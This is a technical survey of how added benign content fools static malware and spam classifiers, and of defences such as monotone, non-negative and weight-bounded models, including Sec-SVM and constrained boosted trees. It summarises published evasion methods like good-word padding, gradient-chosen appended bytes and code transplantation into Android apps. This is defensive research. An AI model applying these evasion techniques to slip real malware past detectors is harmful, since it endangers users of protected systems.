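# Malware classifiers that added content cannot fool: monotone, non-negative and certified detectors

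## How added content fools a malware classifier

A malware detector decides whether a file will do harm. It can run the file in a controlled environment and watch its behaviour (dynamic analysis) or inspect it without running it (static analysis). Static analysis takes few resources and can stop a file before it executes, so antivirus products use it as an early layer of protection. Dynamic analysis takes far more infrastructure, and malware authors can detect that infrastructure and hide the harmful behaviour from it, as Fleshman, Raff and colleagues noted in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018).

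Antivirus software long relied on signatures, patterns taken from known malware, which work poorly on new malware. Vendors have therefore turned to classifiers, models that learn from large collections of labelled files to tell malicious files from benign ones. Many of these classifiers give a file a lower maliciousness score when harmless-looking content is added to it, a weakness researchers first studied in spam filters. In an additive attack, a malware author keeps adding such content until the file passes, without changing the parts that make the malware work.

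### What a static detector reads

A static detector first turns a file into features, which are properties that software can extract without running the file. A Windows executable has a header with basic facts such as where execution starts, a table that lists the file's sections, and the sections themselves, which hold the instructions, the data and the names of imported functions (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Malware Binaries*). Detectors have used imported functions, text strings and byte sequences since at least 2001, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018). Other detectors skip this step and feed raw bytes to a neural network. Of these networks, attackers have studied MalConv, from 2017, the most.

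An Android app comes as a package containing its code and a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. The DREBIN dataset, a standard collection of 129,013 apps, records 545,333 features for each app, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The features include permissions, calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average app has only 48 of these features and the average malicious app has 62.

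A PDF file has a body of numbered objects, a table that indexes them, and a short header and trailer. PDFrate, an online research service for detecting malicious PDFs, computed 202 features from each file, including its size, the length of the author's name and the number of forms. It searched the raw bytes for patterns without properly parsing the document, which was fast but missed anything inside compressed objects.

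Converting a file to features loses much of its information. A list of permissions and function names does not record which code calls which, or whether any code uses a given item. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) call this a representation gap in *More Is Never Less*, and additive attacks exploit it.

### From features to a verdict

The simplest classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up:

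s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, d is the number of features, and b is a constant that includes the decision threshold. The classifier labels the file malicious when s(x) is zero or more. Training tends to give positive weights to features that are more common in malware and negative weights to those more common in benign files.

Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of malicious files that the detector flags, also called recall or sensitivity), but it also raises the false positive rate (the share of benign files flagged). Since benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% scans 1,000 malicious and 99,000 benign files. It flags 900 malicious files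 and 990 benign ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 48%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is 0.62. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUC and still detect few malicious files at the very low false positive rates that a vendor needs.

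For this reason vendors often set the threshold conservatively, and Anderson and colleagues point out that this helps attackers. A malicious file only has to score below the threshold to avoid an alarm, even if it still looks more malicious than benign.

In an invented example, an app asks for permission to send text messages (weight 2.4), reads the phone's identifier (1.9) and contacts a suspicious network address (1.7). The constant b is −3.0, so the score is 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, well above the threshold. The attacker adds four manifest entries that are common in benign apps, with weights −1.1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.6. These sum to −3.4, so the score drops to −0.4 and the app passes. It still sends the messages and contacts the address. The attack works whenever the negative weights of the features that the attacker can add outweigh the file's margin above the threshold, and the best strategy is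 to add the most negative ones first.

Neural networks are harder to write out by hand, but many begin the same way. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of an ordinary network that takes yes/no features also sums one contribution per feature, though each one is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Benign features can cancel malicious ones in this layer too.

### Why attackers add and seldom remove

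Removing evidence risks breaking the malware, because the evidence is often something the malware needs to work. An app that no longer has permission to send text messages cannot send them. Changing a single byte can break a Windows executable, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues note that even inserting bytes into an existing section requires correcting the header and the section table. Appending bytes to the end of the file requires no such corrections, and adding an entry to an app's manifest takes one line.

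A defender can sometimes strip out the padding, because the section table shows which bytes belong to no section. But an attacker can also put the new content in a proper section that the program never reaches. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) observe that obfuscated malware makes it hard to tell whether a section is really unused. They also cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading PDF detectors used only additions. Attackers have little reason to try anything more laborious while additions work.

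A white-box attacker knows the model and its weights, while a black-box attacker can only query it or guess how it works. A feature-space attack changes the list of features directly, whereas a problem-space attack changes the file itself while keeping it runnable. Success is usually measured by the evasion rate, the share of initially detected malicious files that the classifier labels benign after the attack.

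### Spam, PDFs, apps and raw bytes, 2004 to 2018

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated detection as a game in which the adversary is penalized for each change to a message and rewarded when spam gets through. The filter was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which amounts to a weighted sum like the one above. In the simplest scenario, the adversary could only add words, at most 20 per message. On a corpus with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it.

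They then built a filter that works out which messages such an adversary would have altered, and it missed only 93. However, this filter was given the adversary's exact costs and strategy, which no real filter has. When the two sides took turns over many rounds, words went in and out of use and the contest never reached a stable state.

An attacker may not need access to a classifier to fool it with added content. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, both trained on Hotmail users' mail. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, adding 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes,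 and adding 149 got half past logistic regression, with no access to either filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for logistic regression after more than 60,000 queries, or 59 and 20 after a few thousand.

The logistic regression filter had 31% fewer misses than the naive Bayes filter at the same false positive rate, but an attacker who could query the filters fooled it more easily because a single feature could lower a message's score further. On a scale where −1 is enough to get the median blocked message through, its most negative feature had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes.

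Almost a decade later, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov applied the idea to PDFrate, a deployed malware detector. They inserted dummy content that PDF viewers ignore but PDFrate's pattern search picked up. This let them set about a sixth of the features freely and increase the values of another sixth. The scores of 100 malicious files fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%, and to about 28% when the attacker also knew the type of classifier and had its training data. PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that vote, so the weakness is not confined to classifiers that use weighted sums.

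Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on DREBIN features. Their white-box attack computes how strongly each absent feature would push the network towards "benign", adds the strongest one, and repeats. They added only manifest entries, at most 20 per app, to keep the total within a normal range. Depending on the network's size and training mix, between 35% and 84% of the malware it had detected then evaded it. For their main design, two layers of 200 units, the range was 63% to 78%, with 11 to 15 additions on average. Anderson and colleagues rightly object that the attack stayed in feature space and never produced an actual app, although adding a manifest line is about as easy as changing a real app gets.

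In 2018 several groups attacked MalConv by appending bytes. Random bytes had little effect. Kolosnjaji and colleagues chose each byte with a gradient method adapted from Biggio, Corona and colleagues' *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Appending 10,000 such bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, let 60% of their malware evade detection. In *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) achieved an evasion rate of about 99% with fewer than 1,000 bytes. The same bytes still worked when moved to the middle of the file, and in 75% of cases when copied into a different malicious file. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, attribute the weakness to MalConv's failure to encode where in the file a pattern occurs.

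These rates may be somewhat inflated. Both groups trained their own copies of MalConv on fewer than 20,000 files, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues concede that a small dataset may make evasion easier. The malicious files in Kreuk and colleagues' training data also lacked their headers, which may have given the network a shortcut to learn.

### Early defences

The first remedy was retraining, the only one Lowd and Meek found to work. After a spam filter learned from messages containing the overused good words, detection returned to roughly its old level, but they tested the retrained filters against the same word lists. Šrndić and Laskov trained PDFrate on anticipated attacks, as its designers had proposed. This worked only when the real attack matched the expected one exactly; otherwise detection accuracy fell below 10%. When Grosse and colleagues added 100 adversarial examples to one network's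 training data, evasion fell modestly, from 73% to 67%. With 250 examples, it rose to as much as 79%.

Using fewer features leaves the attacker fewer options, but it mostly made evasion easier. When Grosse and colleagues trained only on manifest features, evasion reached 99% in the worst case, because each remaining feature had more influence. Distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs instead of on hard labels, worked better. It tends to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Evasion fell to 38.5% in the best case, but the classifier missed more malware. On images, distillation had reduced the success rate of attacks to around 5%.

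Grosse and colleagues found distillation and retraining promising but could not recommend feature reduction. That seems too favorable to distillation, because an attacker who gets nearly four files in ten past the distilled classifier with 20 extra manifest lines can try again with 40. When Lowd and Meek trained their logistic regression filter to keep its weights smaller, attackers needed 60 to 100% more words. But some weights were still negative, so attackers still had good words to add.

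### Monotone scores and the one-sided attacker

The more radical option is to forbid benign evidence from lowering the score at all. A function f of d features is monotone (strictly speaking, non-decreasing) if for any two feature vectors x and x′

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A monotone classifier's maliciousness score f never falls when some features rise and none fall. If the classifier detects a file x and an attacker adds content that changes features only by raising them, the new score f(x′) is at least f(x), which already met the threshold, so the file stays detected. This holds however much content the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

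Conversely, only a monotone score resists additions at every threshold. If f is not monotone, there are vectors x and x′ with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i but f(x) > f(x′). With a threshold between the two scores, the classifier flags x but not x′. Herzog and colleagues credit Gimenez and colleagues with proving that monotonicity is both sufficient and necessary for this kind of robustness.

A weighted sum is monotone exactly when no weight is negative. The four manifest entries in the example would then contribute zero or more, and the app's score would stay at or above 3.0. Fleshman and colleagues, in their paper on non-negative networks, explain that with yes/no features and no negative weights, the constant b has to be negative, or every file would count as malicious. Benign files still help during training to set how much suspicious evidence an alarm requires, but no benign feature can lower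 a file's score afterwards. The classifier will therefore probably lose some accuracy on ordinary files.

The guarantee concerns features, and adding content to a file can lower some of them. A permission that is already present stays present, but PDFrate's features included the relative positions of certain keywords, which shift when the file grows.

A monotone classifier is easy to fool in the other direction, since adding enough suspicious content to any harmless program will get it flagged. This weakness matters less in malware detection than in most other uses, because hardly anyone wants that to happen. Grosse and colleagues remark that an honest developer has no interest in seeing an app blocked. Dalvi and colleagues had already made the same assumption in their game, where the adversary alters only malicious items and gains nothing from a false alarm. This assumption leaves out a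 saboteur who wants a rival's program flagged, though the saboteur would first need a way to alter the rival's file.

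## Limiting the weight of every feature in Android detectors

A classifier that ignores benign evidence will probably lose some accuracy, so some researchers instead let benign features count but limited the weight of each one. Adding good words to spam had fooled filters because a few of those words had strongly negative weights. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, therefore spread the weights as evenly as possible over the features during training. An attacker then has to change many features instead of a few to get the same effect.

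Averaging many linear classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data and of the features, has a similar effect because the average is itself a linear classifier, usually with more even weights. Fleshman and colleagues see Grosse and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to use fewer features as a related idea, but evening out the weights still uses all the features.

### Sec-SVM

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, turned evenness into a hard limit and applied it to DREBIN. Besides the dataset, DREBIN is the name of a detector, a linear classifier light enough to run on the phone itself. It also shows the user which features contributed most to a verdict. The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which means that training looks for the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. Its score s is the weighted sum of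 yes/no features described above, and training minimizes

½ (w₁² + … + w_d²) + C Σ max(0, 1 − yₐ s(a))

The sum runs over all training apps a, and yₐ is +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a benign one. The term inside the sum is the hinge loss, which is zero when an app's score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1 and grows linearly as the score falls short of that. The first term penalizes large weights, and the constant C sets the balance between this penalty and the loss.

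An ordinary SVM thus already discourages large weights, but a feature that separates the classes well can still earn one. Sec-SVM, the secure version, minimizes the same expression under an extra condition for every feature j:

lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ

The bounds can differ from feature to feature, so a defender could give more weight to features that attackers find hard to manipulate. Demontis and colleagues used the same two bounds for all features because it is difficult to know which ones are hard to manipulate.

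Training uses stochastic gradient descent, starting from random weights within the bounds. At each step, the algorithm uses a small random subset of the apps to find a direction that lowers the objective, moves the weights in that direction, and resets any weight that has crossed a bound to that bound. It stops when the objective barely changes. The problem remains convex with the bounds, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When the bounds are tight, most weights end up equal to one of them.

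### What a bound on the weights guarantees

Let c be the largest absolute weight that the bounds allow, and suppose an attacker changes k yes/no features, turning the feature vector x into x′. The constant b and the unchanged features cancel out of the difference between the two scores, which leaves

s(x) − s(x′) = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ≤ Σ |wⱼ| ≤ kc

where both sums run over the k changed features. The first inequality holds because a yes/no feature changes by exactly 1, and the second because no weight exceeds c in size. To evade detection the attacker must push the score below zero, so kc has to be larger than s(x). In other words, the attacker needs more than s(x)/c changes.

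If an app scores 3.0 above the threshold and the classifier has c = 0.2, each change lowers the score by at most 0.2. Fifteen changes can at best bring the score down to the threshold of zero, which still counts as malicious under the rule used here, so the attacker needs at least 16. In the earlier example with unlimited weights, four manifest entries were enough.

That comparison overstates the bounded classifier's advantage, because the limit applies to suspicious features too. The three features that exposed the app as malware in the earlier example had weights of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7. Under a limit of 0.2, they contribute at most 0.6 together. If b is −1.0, an app needs 20 suspicious features at the limit to reach a margin of 3.0. Resistance to evasion depends on the size of an app's margin relative to the limit, and shrinking b and all the weights by the same factor doesn't change that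 resistance.

A defender can gain more robustness by setting different lower and upper bounds on the weights. An attacker who can only add features benefits only from negative weights, so only the lower bound limits the attack. With a lower bound of −0.1, the attacker must add at least 30 features to use up the same margin of 3.0, even if positive weights can be as high as 1. This minimum grows without limit as the lower bound approaches zero, and at zero the classifier is monotone.

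A negative lower bound on the weights forces an attacker to add more features but doesn't prevent evasion, because it limits how much each addition can lower the score and not the total reduction. If 1,000 absent features each have a weight of −0.2, adding them all subtracts 200 from the score. The average malicious app in DREBIN has only 62 features, so nearly all the others are available to add.

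Demontis and colleagues derived their method from a version of this inequality. They define a classifier's sensitivity as the drop in score per changed feature, and show that it never exceeds the largest absolute weight. They also cite a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that connects the choice of penalty to the kind of attack. Penalizing the sum of squared weights, as an ordinary SVM does, amounts to preparing for worst-case noise that changes every feature slightly. But an attacker who adds permissions changes a few features completely and leaves the rest alone. The right penalty for that attack is on the largest absolute weight, and bounding all the weights has essentially the same effect.

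### Two changes against fifteen

The experiments used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the DREBIN data. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. Each of ten runs used 30,000 apps for training and gave another 30,000 to simulated attackers who had no access to the training data. The remaining apps formed the test set. Out of more than a million features, Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. Later detectors adopted the same number of features, according to Herzog and colleagues.

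To choose the two bounds, they scored each candidate pair on its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, plus a bonus for its average detection rate under a simulated white-box attack. They kept the bonus small to avoid losing more detection than necessary when there is no attack.

They simulated attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier's weights and changes the features with the largest ones first.
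- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, trains a substitute classifier on other data, and attacks that.
- The mimicry attacker knows the features but not the algorithm, and makes malware resemble benign apps by changing first the features whose frequency differs most between the two.

The attackers could only add features in one setting, while in the other they could also remove features from the code but never from the manifest. All the attacks took place in feature space.

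Without an attack, the averaged ensemble of SVMs did best, detecting over 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind; Fleshman and colleagues put Sec-SVM at 95%. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after only two changes per app, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall as far. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen is only 7.5 times two. Detection rates fall further as attackers make more changes. The largest weights averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

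The mimicry attacker did less damage per change, but after many changes the malicious apps' feature vectors became almost identical to those of benign apps, and no learning algorithm can separate identical vectors. Demontis and colleagues attribute this problem to the features. They also trained a Sec-SVM on only manifest features, which an attacker can hardly remove, but this version detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

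They tested ordinary obfuscation as well, running about 1,500 malicious apps through a commercial tool that developers use to protect their code from copying. It renames components, encrypts strings or encrypts whole classes. Every classifier still detected at least 90% of the obfuscated apps at a 1% false positive rate, because the tool left the manifest mostly intact and did not target any of the classifiers.

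Against the ordinary SVM, the perfect-knowledge attacker often added a permission to use stored credentials, which only 0.05% of malware requests. Against Sec-SVM, it mostly removed suspicious features, such as a call that reads the name of the phone network, because the procedure for choosing the bounds had set a tighter limit on benign evidence than on malicious evidence. Sec-SVM therefore partly resembled a classifier without negative weights, although this was not an explicit requirement.

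Demontis and colleagues argued that fifteen changes are a lot in a real app, although Grosse and colleagues allowed their attacker 20 manifest lines. They acknowledged that manifest entries are generally safe to add and that a web address can go into a method that nothing calls. But a detector could ignore uncalled methods, which would force the attacker to alter code that runs. Android closes an app that passes the wrong type of value to a system function, so a single mistake can ruin the malware. Sec-SVM's practical value therefore depended on how hard it is to change many features without breaking the app. Demontis and colleagues also recommended retraining often and varying the training data, to keep attackers from learning the weights.

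### Moving working code from benign apps

Two years later, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, evaded Sec-SVM fairly easily with actual apps, using a technique called software transplantation. In an earlier attack of this kind, by Yang and colleagues, most of the altered apps stopped working, typically after about ten modifications, and the attack would probably have failed against Sec-SVM.

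The attacker starts with the features that have the most negative weights and finds benign apps that contain them. A program-analysis tool cuts out the code in each app that produces the feature and everything that code needs to be valid. The attacker collects these pieces in advance and measures which features each one adds. For a given malicious app, the attacker chooses the pieces that lower its score the most until the total falls below the threshold, then inserts them all at once.

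The inserted code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. The code sits behind a condition that is always false at run time but that a static analyser cannot easily prove false, so a tool that strips out dead code leaves it in place. This answers the objection about uncalled methods. Pierazzi and colleagues allowed each piece of inserted code at most one new permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a quick check that would not catch every fault.

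A transplanted piece of code brings along features that the attacker did not intend to add, such as other system calls it makes. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker discards any piece whose total effect makes an app look more malicious.

The attack was tested on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. In the weaker version, an app only had to cross the classifier's threshold for benign apps. In the stronger version, it had to score well inside the range of ordinary benign apps.

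| Classifier and attack | Test malware detected before the attack (of 5,952) | Altered apps built without a tool error | Evasion among those built |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weaker attack | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| SVM, stronger attack | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, weaker attack | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, stronger attack | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% figure excludes apps on which the transplantation software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues regard these crashes as bugs in a research prototype, and a determined attacker could presumably fix many of them. Still, crashes became more frequent as the attack had to move more code, so weight limits did make the attack less reliable. If every crash counts as a detection, Sec-SVM detects about 14% of the test malware under the weaker attack, and the ordinary SVM about 9%.

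Those five points came with a large loss of detection before the attack, when Sec-SVM detected 69% of the malware and the ordinary SVM 90%. This gap is far larger than in the 2017 experiments. Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen the weight limit so that AUC would fall by no more than 2%, but a small fall in AUC can accompany a large loss of detection at a particular threshold. Part of the gap comes from their implementation, which did not converge as well as the standard SVM software. The two classifiers may also have had different false positive rates at these thresholds, so the 21-point gap is only a rough measure of the detection lost by limiting the weights.

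Evading Sec-SVM required adding, on average, more than 50 of the 10,000 features that the classifier used. The inequality above held, as it must, and the attacker had to change many features. But the assumption that each change takes the attacker effort failed, because one piece of transplanted code adds many features at once and software inserts it automatically. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Most of the altered apps stayed within the normal range for benign apps in size and other general statistics, and those that evaded Sec-SVM looked little different from those that evaded the ordinary SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the 2017 evaluation did, overestimates the robustness of the defence.

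Later work, such as *DroidBreaker* (2026), criticizes transplantation mainly for adding too many side-effect features, which leaves the altered apps far from optimal. This gives defenders little reassurance, because a more precise attack would need to add less.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of Pierazzi and colleagues' paper under the same title. One possible response to such attacks is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered malware. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, credit the extended paper with finding that training on realistic altered apps helps preserve accuracy on ordinary files and makes a classifier more robust. Their own experiments on Android malware supported the first finding, but the gain in robustness depended on the data, the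 features and the type of classifier. They suspect that linear models are at a disadvantage because they have so little flexibility that adjusting to new attacks may undo earlier training.

### Can a sparse model be secure?

Demontis and colleagues concluded more generally from their bounds that a linear classifier has to trade sparsity against security. A sparse model gives most features a weight of zero, which makes it compact and easy to explain, but an attacker can defeat it by changing the few features it uses. A secure model, they argue, bases its decision on many features, some of them redundant, and is harder to store and describe. This makes DREBIN's explanations less useful, since a list of the most suspicious features is little help to the user when hundreds of them have the same weight.

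Non-negative models are a counterexample, at least against additive attacks. In Fleshman and colleagues' models, the constraint pushes the weights of benign features towards zero and leaves a smaller set of suspicious ones, but adding content still cannot lower the score. In the extreme case, a classifier that gave a positive weight to one permission and zero to everything else would be a poor detector, but added content could not make it miss an app it already detected.

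Which side is right depends on what the attacker can do. Demontis and colleagues measure sensitivity with absolute weights, so they treat a large positive weight as just as dangerous as a large negative one. That is correct for an attacker who can remove features as well as add them, which is the kind of attacker they chose their bounds against. The one-permission classifier fails once such an attacker finds a way to do without the permission. If the attacker can only add features, positive weights are harmless and the trade-off disappears. Most attacks on malware detectors have only added features, so the claim seems too broad as Demontis and colleagues state it.

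Transplantation makes the distinction more important. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real files can succeed only if some permitted change to the features would also succeed. Many such changes work against Sec-SVM, so the attacker only has to find code that produces them. No change that only adds features can evade a monotone classifier, so inserting donor code cannot help the attacker.

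Pierazzi and colleagues call monotone classifiers a promising direction, but they also raise the possibility of a reverse transplant, in which the attacker moves a minimal amount of malicious code into a benign app. Monotonicity gives no protection if that code already scores below the threshold. The new app may lack many of the original malware's suspicious features, which has the same effect on the classifier as removing them.

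## Boosted trees whose score can only rise

A linear classifier with no negative weights is monotone, but a feature adds the same amount to its score whatever else the file contains. Some evidence matters mainly in combination. Many legitimate programs start automatically with Windows, and some use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents appear only when it runs. A program that does both may deserve much more suspicion than one that does either alone. Decision trees can represent such combinations and still be monotone.

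In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a monotone detector from decision trees and tested it on over a million Windows programs. They took the features from an earlier detector by Miller and colleagues, which had no protection against evasion. They cite a finding by Zhong and colleagues that an attacker who knows the model can evade it by changing five features on average.

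### How boosting adds up trees

A decision tree sorts files with a series of yes/no tests, called splits, on their features. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a number called its weight. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees:

f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

Here f_m(x) is the weight of the leaf that file x reaches in tree m. Training adds one tree at a time, leaves the earlier trees unchanged, and fits each new tree to the sum's remaining errors.

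To see how a leaf gets its weight, let p be the current estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, and let y be 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a benign one. With the usual logistic loss, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the score is g = p − y, and the second is h = p(1 − p). If G and H are the sums of g and h over the training files in a leaf, the best weight is

w = −G / (H + λ)

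where λ is a constant that keeps weights small. XGBoost, the boosting library that Incer and colleagues used, tries out possible splits and keeps the one that lowers the loss the most.

Suppose that every file starts at p = 0.5 and that λ is zero. A leaf of the first tree with m malicious and n benign files then gets the weight

w = 2(m − n) / (m + n)

which is 2 if all its files are malicious and −2 if all are benign.

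### How XGBoost keeps a tree monotone

The user tells XGBoost which features may only raise the score. When a split tests one of these features, the branch for higher values must not get a lower weight than the other branch. Otherwise XGBoost gives the split a gain of minus infinity (in the source file *split_evaluator.h*), so training never chooses it.

This rule is not enough by itself. For example, a training set might contain 100 packed files and 100 unpacked ones. If 80 of the packed files are malicious, their branch gets a weight of 1.2. If 30 of the unpacked files are malicious, their branch gets −0.8. Packing raises the score, so the split is allowed.

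The next split divides the unpacked files by whether they set a startup key, an entry in the Windows registry that launches a program whenever the computer starts. Twenty do, and 18 of those are malicious, so their leaf would get a weight of 1.6. The other 80 include 12 malicious files and get −1.4. This split also gives the higher score to files that have the feature, but the tree is no longer monotone. If the author of an unpacked program that sets a startup key packs it, its score drops from 1.6 to 1.2.

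Bartley, Liu and Reynolds (2019), in *Enhanced Random Forest Algorithms for Partially Monotone Ordinal Classification*, name two R libraries, GBM and Arborist, that check monotonicity only at individual splits. A detector built with that method would have no guarantee that added content can't lower its score.

XGBoost prevents the problem by passing bounds down the tree. After a split on a constrained feature, it takes the midpoint between the weights of the two branches. No leaf below the lower branch may exceed the midpoint, and no leaf below the higher branch may fall short of it. Later splits inherit these bounds and can tighten them. In the example, the midpoint between −0.8 and 1.2 is 0.2, so the leaf that would have had a weight of 1.6 gets 0.2:

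| | No startup key | Startup key |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Packed | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Neither packing a program nor adding a startup key can now lower its score.

The same reasoning works for a tree of any size in which every feature is constrained. If file x′ has some higher feature values than file x and no lower ones, the two files follow the same path until a split separates them. That split tests a feature whose value is higher in x′, so x takes the lower branch and x′ the higher one. Every leaf x can then reach has a weight at or below the midpoint, and every leaf x′ can reach has a weight at or above it. If no split separates the files, they end in the same leaf and get the same weight. In both cases f_m(x) ≤ f_m(x′).

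This holds for every tree m, and adding up the inequalities gives f(x) ≤ f(x′), so a sum of monotone trees is monotone. XGBoost multiplies each tree by a positive learning rate, which doesn't change the direction of the inequalities. A sum can also be monotone when some of its trees are not, so requiring every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary.

The bounds are stricter than necessary too. In the example, 90% of the files in the leaf weighted 0.2 are malicious, yet the tree gives them an almost neutral score. A ceiling of 1.2 would have kept the tree monotone. Bartley and colleagues show that midpoint bounds can badly distort large trees, and they expect this to hurt random forests, whose deep trees are trained independently and cannot correct each other's errors. Boosting is less affected because its trees are shallow and later trees can correct earlier ones. Incer and colleagues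 limited their trees to a depth of five in the main tests.

The documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* describes another side effect. XGBoost's faster training methods try only some of the possible splits, and the constraints may rule out all of those, which leaves trees unnecessarily shallow. The page suggests trying more cut-off values per feature, but that would not help with yes/no features, which can be split in only one way.

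### Looser bounds in LightGBM

LightGBM, another boosting library, also used midpoint bounds at first. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) proposed two replacements that impose only the bounds a tree needs.

Suppose that the packed files in the example have also been split by startup key. The 60 without one include 42 malicious files and get a weight of 0.8, while the 40 with one include 38 malicious files and get 1.8. The unpacked files with a startup key would still get 1.6 if there were no constraint. What they actually get depends on the method:

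| Method in LightGBM | Ceiling for unpacked files with a startup key | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.2, the midpoint of the first split | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 0.8, the lowest weight on the packed side | 0.8 |
| Advanced | 1.8, the weight of packed files with a startup key | 1.6 |

The intermediate method replaces the midpoint with the actual weights on the other side of the split and updates them as the tree grows. It keeps only one ceiling and one floor per leaf, so it still compares leaves it doesn't need to compare. For example, an attacker cannot turn an unpacked program with a startup key into a packed one without a startup key just by adding content, so the first can safely score higher. The advanced method avoids this restriction by keeping separate bounds for different feature values, but in extreme cases it takes twice as long to train.

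Auguste and colleagues tested the methods on census data, predicting which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Compared with midpoint bounds, their best combination lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the point where the loss was lowest. These gains are small, but only three features had constraints. A malware detector may constrain all of its features, so its gain could be quite different.

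The best combination also included a penalty on constrained splits near the top of the tree, where they restrict the most leaves. This penalty helps little when every feature is constrained, because there are no unconstrained splits to choose instead.

LightGBM now offers all three methods but still uses the basic one by default, although its documentation warns that this method "over-constrains the predictions". The documentation also warns that if a user chooses trees with a linear model in each leaf, LightGBM applies the constraints to the splits but not to those linear models. This matters more for security, because an attacker might then be able to lower the score within a leaf.

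### Features that attackers can change in only one direction

A monotone score protects against additions only if additions never lower a feature. Incer and colleagues therefore went through the 13 categories of features in Miller and colleagues' detector and asked which changes an attacker could make cheaply and without risk to the malware's function. For a yes/no feature, there are four possibilities:

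- If neither change is easy, the feature is safe to use.
- If only the change from 0 to 1 is easy, the feature is safe in a monotone classifier. Most of the features they kept are of this kind.
- If only the change from 1 to 0 is easy, the feature becomes safe once its coding is reversed.
- If both changes are easy, the feature has to go.

The assumed attacker knows the classifier completely and can make any number of easy changes, but has not tampered with the training data.

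Several features were unsafe but could be repaired. A Windows program can import library functions statically, through a list in the file, or load them while it runs. Malware authors can easily switch between the two, which would turn one feature off and another on. Incer and colleagues merged static and dynamic imports into a single feature, which stays at 1 after the switch. Malware authors can still add imports that the program never uses, but to remove one it needs, they usually have to find another way to do the same thing.

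*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) applies the same idea to interchangeable system calls. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, the first count falls and the second rises, but their sum doesn't change.

The packer features had a similar problem. The original detector had a separate feature for each packer, so a malware author could switch to a different one. The repaired version has one feature that is 1 if any of three tools detects a packer. An author can easily start using a packer, but an author who already uses one presumably has a reason, such as hiding from antivirus software, and would lose that benefit by stopping.

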